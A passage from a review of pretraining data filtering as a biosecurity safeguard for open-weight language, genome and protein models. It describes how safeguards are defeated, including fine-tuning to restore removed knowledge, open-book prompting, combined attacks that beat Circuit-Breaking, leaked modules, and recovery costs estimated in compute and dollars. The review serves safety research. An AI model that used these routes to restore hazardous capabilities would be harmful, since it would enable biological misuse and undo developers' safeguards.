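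There are better reasons to think an attacker would have trouble finding suitable data. The study tested proxy knowledge, which Li and colleagues chose because it was safe to publish. Text that would actually help someone build a weapon is presumably scarcer and takes more expertise to recognise. The attack in the study also used unusually relevant text, because the fine-tuning papers included those from which the test questions came. A real attacker would seldom have text so close to the goal. The filtered models still failed to catch up, which counts in favour of filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues built the filter's keyword list from the same collection of papers, so the filter may have removed the tested material more thoroughly than the rest of the subject.

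*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* likewise describes restoring the removed content as reasonably efficient for a developer but "still quite expensive for an adversary". This is probably because the developer still has the removed text. In protein models, where researchers had the missing sequences, full recovery cost about $80 even for the largest model.

How well scarce data protects a model depends on whom the developer is worried about. In the blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say they don't expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited good data, but hope it will be enough against people who have little. That may well describe an individual with no background in biology, but not a state laboratory or the kind of team Tse and colleagues describe, which is competent enough to restore the knowledge once and republish the weights. O'Brien and colleagues concede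 that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling hazardous text relates to the effect of training on it. Until someone measures this, a developer can't quantify the protection that scarce data provides.

### When the answer is in the prompt

An attacker who can put the missing information in the prompt, by hand or with a search tool, may not need to retrain the model. To test whether a filtered model can use such information, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP collection. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

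The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version, where the prompt contained only the question. In the open-book version, the prompt also included the abstract, and they scored close to the unfiltered model, which shows that filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read them in a prompt.

The test is generous to the attacker in one respect, because the prompt always held a short passage containing the answer and nothing misleading, as if the search tool were perfect. Real searches also return irrelevant and contradictory documents, and a model that knows the subject should be better at telling which to trust. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap in the open-book scores may reflect what the twin could add from memory. The experiment shows that a filtered model can repeat what it has just read, but it didn't test how well the model can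 apply that information to a harder task, such as drawing a plan from twenty papers, where the gap might widen.

Circuit-Breaking helps when the information is in the prompt, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with Circuit-Breaking did poorly even when the prompt included the abstract. The two methods therefore complement each other, since filtering helps against fine-tuning and Circuit-Breaking helps against documents in the prompt.

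Combining filtering with Circuit-Breaking fails when an attacker both fine-tunes the model and gives it a relevant passage. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the open-book test, and no defence in the study withstood this. The result is unsurprising given the separate tests, since fine-tuning undoes the Circuit-Breaking and the passage then supplies the facts. It is still serious for open-weight release, because the attack requires a relevant document and the weights, which the developer has already released.

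O'Brien has since abandoned the paper's defence on this point, which was that someone able to find the document could read it without the model. In a post from autumn 2026, he says the argument relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He writes that he can program and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, someone who can find and read a virology paper may still benefit greatly from a model that works through it with them.

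He now considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight safety, because attackers can fine-tune the model or supply the information in the prompt, and he worries that *Deep Ignorance* painted "a too rosy picture". He thinks a robust safeguard would also have to survive fine-tuning and stop the model from reasoning about hazardous material in the prompt. He sees no existing technique that developers could simply scale up to achieve this. Capable models can now do more with a document, which makes the 2025 paper's open-book result more worrying than it was on publication.

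The weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give trusted researchers the model with a database on the hazardous subject, and give everyone else the same model without the database. A developer that publishes the weights cannot control what users put in the prompt.

### Facts and tendencies

Other attempts to make models safer by filtering have gone less well. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) removed toxic and other harmful text from training data. Both teams then trained the models to behave safely and found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate through the prompt than the unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

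O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and one trained on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on about 3,900 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, then had GPT-4o grade the replies to 250 new requests on willingness to help and quality of the help. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt this way, and it was substantially easier to corrupt than the unfiltered model when the attacker put examples of compliance in the prompt instead. Circuit-Breaking protected both models.

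Deep Ignorance proposes that filtering can work for precise knowledge but will do little about tendencies. Details of how a particular virus replicates appear in relatively few documents, so a model trained without those documents has little else to learn them from. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a bad request, requires no such detail. A model can pick it up from ordinary fiction and argument, and a handful of examples is enough to bring it out.

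This fits the results, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and the comparison behind it is not well controlled. The two sets of models differ in size, and only the smaller ones had learned to follow instructions. One set was also tested on recalling facts and the other on refusing requests. A cleaner experiment would filter both kinds of text from the same data and attack the resulting models in the same way.

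If the hypothesis is right, filtering out weapons-related text gives a developer no grounds for saying that the model will refuse to help. The filtered model may only contain less information than the unfiltered one, and be just as likely to help once a user supplies what is missing.

The line between facts and other abilities may also be less firm than the hypothesis needs. Someone replying to O'Brien's summary of the study asked whether a model could work out the missing knowledge from general physics and chemistry if a user described the desired effect without naming the weapon. Some facts probably couldn't be worked out this way, such as which mutation turned up in a given experiment, and many WMDP-Bio questions are of that sort. Design principles and troubleshooting methods are easier to reconstruct, especially for models that reason better. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak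 to test this seriously.

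## Filtering single tokens, and what happens as models grow

Both Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues kept or discarded whole documents. If a long web page contains one hazardous paragraph, a developer who filters this way must either discard the page or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a preprint from early 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tested this at six model sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so their results also give some idea of how the effect of filtering changes as models grow.

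The researchers filtered out medical content as a harmless stand-in for content about weapons. Models small enough for their budget know too little about dangerous subjects for a test to detect what filtering removes, while medicine has plenty of public exams. Even their largest models did poorly on those exams after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to a web collection chosen for its educational value. The forget domain covered diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, virology and infectious disease. Non-medical biology was in the retain domain and was the main check for whether filtering also removed knowledge the models were meant to keep.

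### Labelling every token

The word "virus" can be medical or refer to computer security, depending on the words around it. Nobody had a large collection of text with a label on every token, so Rathi and Radford made one automatically. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, Google's open-weight model, into thousands of separate features. One language model described what each feature responded to, and another used the descriptions to pick out 600 medical features.

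A token was labeled medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, or if it activated one of them at all and was next to a token already labeled medical. Repeating the second rule until no labels changed extended the labels from single words such as "catheter" to phrases such as "insert the catheter".

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It combines two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, so it can use the context on both sides of a word. On web text it reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model behind the document filter in *Deep Ignorance*. These scores measure agreement with the automatic labels, which contain mistakes.

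The researchers tried two ways of treating a flagged token. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but does not train the model to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder, which the model is not trained to predict either. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from their presence in the text. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

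### What a document filter leaves behind

For comparison, Rathi and Radford built a document classifier from the same small models. It flagged 18% of documents as medical, and only half the tokens in those documents were medical according to the automatic labels. Discarding those documents would therefore remove about as much non-medical text as medical text.

The document filter also missed a lot of medical text. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so at least 59% contained some and still passed the filter. Many of these may have contained only a stray medical word or a token wrongly labeled as medical. But in 37% of documents, more than a tenth of the text was medical, and at least half of those documents must have passed.

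Models can learn more from short passages than one might expect. Radford and others trained GPT-2 in 2019 on English documents that contained occasional snippets of French, and it learned some basic French.

To compare the two methods, the researchers varied each classifier's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on what remained. For the same rise in error on medical text, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering did. The advantage could be smaller for weapons, because medical words appear almost everywhere, while the details that matter most for a weapon may be in a few specialised papers that a developer can remove entirely with little loss.

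### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown, the factor by which filtering makes training less efficient on the forget domain. They train a filtered model with an amount of compute C_f and measure its loss on medical text. From a curve fitted through the unfiltered models, they read off C_b, the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

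S = C_f / C_b.

A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size.

The slowdown factor S exaggerates the difference in loss. If the loss of unfiltered models falls with compute as L ∝ C^(−α), a filtered model's loss is S^α times that of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. With an assumed α of 0.05, token removal's slowdown of 7,000 means a loss about 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 means one about 19% higher. Token removal still does much better, but it increases loss by about three times as much, while its slowdown is more than two hundred times as large.

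The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the 30-fold one because it appears to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model trained. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, well within the range trained, while a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to one of about 22 million, smaller than any model in the series.

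The slowdown is a comparison between two ways of training a model from scratch, but an attacker starts from a finished model that has already learned English and a good deal of biology. A large slowdown therefore doesn't directly show how hard the filter is to undo.

The 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions with both document and token filtering, though token filtering gave lower scores on one of the two sets and on the medical part of MMLU. Because scores were so close to chance, exams this difficult may not distinguish a good filter from a much better one. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

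The difference was clearer in written answers. The researchers trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Token filtering cut the rate of correct replies tenfold according to one part of the paper, and up to twentyfold according to another. A token-filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering reduced the rate less, and the model trained that way still connected botulism with food.

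The filtered models could still be trained to refuse. After a short course of refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. These results matter less for an open-weight release, since users can remove the refusals with further training.

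### Teaching the subject back

To simulate an attacker, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss matched that of the unfiltered twin. They compared the filtered models with one that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the domain to be forgotten towards a random pattern. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with tokens removed needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover as the RMU model. The loss-masked model needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model only 1.5 times as many.

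The RMU model recovered first even though it started with three times the loss of the token-removal model. Its loss dropped steeply within a few steps, as one would expect if the knowledge was still in the model, while the filtered models improved gradually.

A 1.5-fold advantage for document filtering is far below the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues claim. Shilov and colleagues made a third comparison, in which an RMU model recovered after 13 million tokens of biology text, roughly a seventh of what their document-filtered models needed.

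| Experiment | Parameters | Subject removed | Unlearning method | Measure of recovery | Advantage of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, documents | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Circuit-Breaking | Test questions | More than 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford, documents | 1.8 billion | Medicine | RMU | Loss | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | 1.8 billion | Medicine | RMU | Loss | 13 times |
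| Shilov and colleagues, weaker filter | 254 million | Biology | RMU | Loss | 6.5 times |
| Shilov and colleagues, stricter filter | 254 million | Biology | RMU | Loss | 7 times |

Model size may explain part of the gap. In Rathi and Radford's series, filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size, so their trend would imply a larger advantage at 6.9 billion parameters. But Shilov and colleagues found a 6.5-fold advantage in a model one seventh the size of Rathi and Radford's largest, so size can't explain the whole gap.

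How recovery is measured probably matters too. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggested that a filtered model can match its unfiltered counterpart's loss well before it can match its answers to questions, whereas an unlearned model recovers quickly on both. Filtering should therefore look better when models are tested with questions than when they are tested on loss.

Both teams used RMU and loss, so something else must explain the difference between the 1.5-fold and 6.5-fold results. The most likely reasons are the subject and the filter. Rathi and Radford's document filter left medical tokens in more than half of all documents, so their model had learned a fair amount of medicine before the attack began. *Deep Ignorance* used a keyword list that was much more aggressive for its subject. How strongly each team applied RMU could also have changed the ratio. Nobody has varied these factors one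 at a time, so a developer can't apply any of the numbers in the table to a new model. "Ten times more robust than unlearning" means little without the name of the unlearning method, and if the unlearned model takes very little effort to attack, a model that takes many times more may still be easy to attack.

In the same experiment, however, larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover the lost capability, whichever filter the researchers had used. Filtering held up better than RMU, but RMU also took a smaller share of pretraining compute to undo as models grew.

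### What labelling errors do

The token classifier disagreed with the automatic labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much worse labels would hurt, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. If the original accuracy is a and the share flipped is r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

If a classifier is 89% accurate, flipping a tenth of its labels raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The researchers then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with these worse labels. The slowdown from filtering fell sharply with the first added errors and more gradually after that. A small drop in quality therefore does the most damage when the classifier is good. Such a drop can happen when the filter is applied to a language or type of document that was missing from its training data.

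A stricter threshold, which removes every token with even a modest probability of being medical, can partly make up for a poor classifier. Large enough models can learn the retain domain from what remains, so with enough compute even a poor classifier can produce a model that is weak in medicine and reasonably good elsewhere. However, the researchers found that more aggressive filters lowered performance in every domain.

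Good token labels would be hard to obtain for text about weapons. However, token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Token classifiers could also improve on labels from a weaker classifier, whereas document classifiers could not. An expert may therefore provide enough information for a token filter just by identifying which papers are hazardous.

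The filter was about ten times less effective when the researchers switched it on only after 40% of training. A developer who adds a filter partway through a training run can truthfully say that it filtered the training data, but that would be much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

### Confining the subject to parts that can be deleted

Gradient routing is an alternative to filtering that allows some hazardous text in the training data. Each training example produces a gradient, a set of small adjustments to the model's parameters. The developer applies the adjustments from examples labelled hazardous only to a reserved group of parameters, then deletes that group after training.

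The argument for routing hazardous text instead of removing it is that routing also helps with text the labels miss. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in a subject, unlabelled examples on that subject mostly adjust those same parameters, an effect researchers call absorption. Deleting the parameters therefore removes much of what the model learned from those examples.

Shilov and colleagues tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, in models of 8 to 64 million parameters. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

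965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

An ordinary filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and leakage was higher in smaller models.

To remove biology from their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. The finished model was worse at biology than either of their document-filtered models, but it retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the model trained with the stricter filter. It took 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same level of general knowledge.

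Under fine-tuning, the model needed as many tokens to recover biology as the one with the stricter filter. Its small lead over the model with the weaker filter may not mean much, because when Shilov and colleagues started from a weakly filtered model with equally poor general knowledge, the two behaved much the same late in fine-tuning. They describe the work as a proof of concept. Spanish is also a convenient subject to remove because it shares so few words with English.

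Roland and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper was mentioned earlier in connection with nuclear physics, worked with larger models. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. During training, text on virology passes through the main network and the virology module, and always adjusts the module. The developer can later delete any combination of modules, so a single training run yields many models, which answers Anthropic's complaint that each filtered training run produces only one.

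With 800 million parameters and four subjects, GRAM came close to separately trained, filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. An unlearning method lost most of its effect when the researchers fine-tuned the model. However, their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens for each subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They say it represents a limited adversary and that a better-equipped one should be able to recover some of the capability even from filtered models.

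GRAM removed subjects more effectively than ordinary filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measure removal by the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the removal had no effect, and lower is better. In 400-million-parameter models with half the labels missing, the ratio was 0.85 for ordinary filtering and 0.60 for GRAM. On general text, where a higher ratio is better, GRAM was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99.

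These ratios are on a different scale from the slowdown of 7,000, although a ratio of 0.60 corresponds to a factor of only 1.7. Rathi and Radford compared models across sizes and removed a subject that pervaded their data. Roland and colleagues compared a model with earlier stages of its twin, and each subject made up only 0.25% of their training text. Much of what any model learns about predicting a virology paper is also ordinary scientific English, which this kind of filter doesn't remove.

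### Using deletion for an open-weight release

Roland and colleagues briefly suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, though AE Studio has an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic calls the results preliminary. GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be".

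A developer releasing a model of this kind could not make the usual claim about filtering, that the published parameters never learned from the sensitive text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, half of the batches of that text also updated the main network, which is the part a developer would publish. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, raising this share from none to all increased the compute ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and from 0.78 to 0.97 after a fine-tuning attack. Almost none of the removal remained after the attack when every batch updated the main network.

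The developer would therefore have to document how much sensitive text updated the shared parameters and estimate how much of that text was unlabeled. It would also have to confirm that the published files leave out the modules, since a setting that only switches them off would be trivial to reverse. The fine-tuning test has to use the model without the modules and enough text to show when it catches up. Security also matters because the removed modules still exist on the developer's computers. Roland and colleagues found that switching a module back on restores its subject to the level of the unfiltered model, so anyone with a leaked module could recover that subject with almost no effort.

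A developer that filters tokens should report the classifier's error rate on real training text, the threshold, the share of tokens affected and when in training the filtering began. It should also state whether it masked or removed the tokens, because the model with tokens removed needed more than four times as much fine-tuning to recover. The developer can report all of this without publishing the hazardous text.

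A simpler option is to train a general model on filtered data, then add each sensitive subject as a small separate adapter and keep the adapters private. The published model would be an ordinary filtered model, which makes the safety claim easier to state and test. Roland and colleagues found that this approach worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, but no better than ordinary filtering when half of the labels were missing.

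### Do the results carry over to the largest models?

In the published results, filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on others. They suspect that small models mostly learn general language, which can be learned from any text, whereas larger ones learn more of what is specific to a subject. However, they did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and their attack used the same half-million tokens at every size, so it became weaker relative to the models as they grew.

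Other evidence suggests that filtering could become less effective as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents, a larger model trained on more data would need a more accurate filter to get the same protection. Rathi and Radford also say the trend toward more effective filtering might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a search tool puts in its prompt.

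Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, was more pessimistic. He wrote on X in 2026 that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. Removing only the most specific material had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, which a developer can no longer enforce after publishing the weights.

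One of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* replied that the post left out most of the information needed to judge it, including how thorough the filter was and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with harmless biology. He said it was also unclear whether the tests were exams or practical tasks, and whether the company had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He wanted a proper study of how filtering changes with scale, which his own group had lacked the computing power to do. Another participant in the discussion thought it plausible that better models can infer the missing knowledge from what they still know, and someone else answered that there seemed to be no evidence for this.

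Wei's account is hard to assess without data, but it may be compatible with the published trends. As a filtered model grows, its loss on the forget domain still falls, but more slowly than its unfiltered counterpart's. The gap between them can therefore widen even as the filtered model improves on the subject.

As a rough illustration, suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and document filtering slows its learning of the filtered subject by a factor of 30. It would then predict text on that subject as well as an unfiltered model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a hundred times what each *Deep Ignorance* model took, and would still have a great deal of knowledge of the subject. With a slowdown of 7,000, the equivalent would be 1.4 × 10²² operations, less than half of what one of those models took, and the model might have little knowledge of the subject. Both slowdowns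 were measured for medicine in models with 1.8 billion parameters, and the trend suggests they would be larger in a bigger model. No one has published the corresponding figure for weapons-related text at any size.

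## Genome and protein models released without viral data

A biological foundation model learns from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers usually publish the weights, and because these models are much smaller than leading language models, others can retrain them more easily. As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, such a model can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controlling access, weights and training data. The developers of two prominent open-weight models chose to control the training data by excluding viral data.

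DNA is a long string made up of four chemical letters called nucleotides. Evo 2, a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute, learns to predict the next letter the way a language model predicts the next word, as *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the ESM-2 family of protein models learns to fill in amino acids that the developer has hidden.

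This training is useful because natural sequences are a record of what evolution has kept. A mutation that breaks a protein rarely survives, so a model trained on enough sequences will usually give it a low probability. To estimate the effect of replacing amino acid a with amino acid b, a researcher hides that position and compares the probabilities the model gives to each:

s = log p(b) − log p(a).

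A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation does damage. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), the press release for Evo 2, reports that the model predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations in a breast cancer gene were benign and which might cause disease. The same kind of score could help someone judge which mutations a virus would tolerate.

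### Filtering by species

O'Brien and colleagues needed thousands of search terms and a classifier to find hazardous biology in web text. Curators of public sequence databases have already done most of the sorting by labelling each entry with a code for the organism it came from. The codes form a tree with all viruses on one branch, so "remove every entry on the virus branch" is a complete rule. The developer can publish this rule without revealing anything secret, and anyone with the same version of the database can apply it and get the same list.

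Narrower filtering rules require more judgement. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a controlled study from October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues sorted viruses by the organisms they infect and by whether they appear on official lists of dangerous pathogens. Nine groups on those lists could not be matched to the database automatically, so the researchers added them by hand. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

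Removing the virus branch leaves other data that could teach a model about viruses. Host genomes contain viral DNA, which databases list under the host, and Evo 2 learned to recognise such stretches in bacteria. Many non-viral proteins also resemble viral ones. A developer who wants to remove those has to set a threshold for similarity, much as text filters require a threshold.

Taxonomy also does not measure danger. A rule about viruses treats a harmless plant virus the same as a lethal human one, so the rule can be clear and still fail to separate dangerous viruses from harmless ones.

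### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, with Nvidia and several universities as partners. It comes in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, and the larger was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues write in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They published the weights, code and training data, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on.

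Arc Institute gives "potential ethics and safety risks" as the reason for the exclusion. Its press release says the scientists left out "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", which would cover many bacteria, although the paper mentions only viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* describes the excluded group as viruses that infect humans, which is far narrower than viruses that infect eukaryotes. Even an exact rule can become vague when paraphrased, so a release claim should quote the rule itself.

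Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human-infecting viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked, whereas its scores for bacterial and human proteins did. According to BioNews, prompts for the excluded viruses produced only random DNA.

These results fit the developers' account, but there was no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. Viral sequences can be hard to predict even for a model that has trained on them. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, an unfiltered model with 650 million parameters predicted viral proteins less well than others, with a loss of 2.19 compared with 1.97. Some of Evo 2's weakness on viruses may therefore have nothing to do with the filter. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*,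 found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes restored some of the missing predictive ability, but without an unfiltered version they could not tell how much of the filter's effect they had reversed.

ESM3-open is an open-weight protein model, and its developers removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe such exclusions as attempts to limit capabilities that could enable misuse. Hayes and colleagues, who developed ESM3, reported the results in *Science* in 2025. As Maiwald and colleagues summarise them, the exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and did little harm to its other performance. The results did not show how hard it would be to undo the exclusion.

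### Twins at five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and several other organisations trained protein models from scratch with the ESM-2 design. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered version at each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model processed about 315 billion tokens, where a token is one amino acid.

They tested four filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did and more.

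| Removed from the training data | Entries removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Viral families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viral families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The filter in the second row is the closest to Evo 2's exclusion. The last filter removes more than four non-viral entries for every viral one. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained only the twin and the models for the two broadest filters.

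The researchers first tested the models on their training task. They hid one amino acid at a time in proteins kept out of training and recorded the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid. Next, they used the models to score mutations and compared the rankings with results from 217 laboratory experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Finally, they checked whether a simple statistical program could use the model's internal activity to identify which amino acids far apart in a protein chain touch when it folds. They ran this test on 1,403 viral proteins and as many non-viral ones of similar length.

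The next table shows the change relative to the matching unfiltered model, for viral proteins only. Each loss figure for the broadest filter is the sum of two differences reported in the paper.

| Parameters | Loss, all viruses removed | Loss, similar proteins removed too | Mutation correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | +0.020 | −0.002 |
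| 150 million | +0.074 | +0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | +0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | +0.259 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 means the filtered model gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower, on a geometric average, than its twin did. With the broadest filter, the probability was about 23% lower. The fall in mutation correlation was statistically significant only in the two largest models. On the structure test, precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 at 3 billion.

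Filtering barely affected performance on non-viral proteins. Loss on them changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and mutation correlation by less than 0.009. The two largest filtered models did slightly better than their unfiltered counterparts on the structure of non-viral proteins. Text filters have not separated hazardous from harmless capabilities this cleanly, probably because a model can learn how non-viral proteins work without training on viral data.

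Filtering had more effect on larger models because the unfiltered twins gained more from viral data as they grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the twin's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, which is 36% as much (confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the twin. A larger filtered model is still better at viral mutations than a smaller one, as with Rathi and Radford's filtered text models.

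Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The three tests gave consistent results, but they can't rule this out because they all used the same models. The researchers also stopped training at 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000. In their 650-million-parameter models, the loss gap was still widening when training stopped, so longer training would probably have made the filter look more effective.

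### Mostly retroviruses

The filter worked unevenly across viral families, which the averages don't show. In the largest model trained without viruses, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for about 78% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The family with the next-largest share accounted for less than 7%.

The loss in mutation prediction was similarly concentrated. Correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus experiments, the only family in which Maiwald and colleagues are confident of any loss. By simple arithmetic, those six experiments account for just over half of the total fall across all 31. Correlation fell by only 0.018 in the nine experiments on the influenza family.

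Filtering reduced performance most on retroviruses, probably because the unfiltered models performed best on them. Across viral families, filtering tended to cause larger drops where the unfiltered model had performed better.

Removing all viruses from the training data of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model raised its loss by 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on the official lists of dangerous pathogens, by 0.070 on proteins from listed pathogens, and by 0.008 on influenza A proteins. The filter thus had the least effect on some of the viruses that biosecurity officials worry about most, which complicates using such results to support a release. The matching model trained without the filter was also weak on those viruses, so publishing it might have added little danger there. But ESM-2 models are poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models, and filtering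 might remove much more capability from a stronger design.

Predicting a hidden amino acid, ranking mutations and finding contacts are only proxies for danger, and no benchmark yet connects them to a person's ability to cause harm, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge. Filtering weakened predictions of how well viral proteins function more than it weakened predictions of their stability, perhaps because a model can learn more about stability from other proteins.

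### Putting the viruses back

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 1.31 billion tokens of the withheld viral proteins to see how long the effect of filtering would last. They counted a model as recovered when it matched its unfiltered counterpart's average. They tested only at intervals, so the amount of fine-tuning each model needed to recover is given as a range.

Average performance recovered at every size, on both loss and mutation prediction. The most expensive case was loss at 3 billion parameters, which took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. An H100, a common data-centre processor from Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the researchers assumed that training would reach 34% of that:

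24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds ≈ 20 hours.

At $4 an hour, the upper limit is $79. Recovering mutation prediction in the same model took at most 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $23.

The paper doesn't state how much computing the original training took, but a standard approximation multiplies parameters by tokens by six. This gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 5,700 exaFLOPs. On this arithmetic, recovery took at most 24 / 5,700, or 0.4% of the computing used for pretraining. The token counts give the same share.

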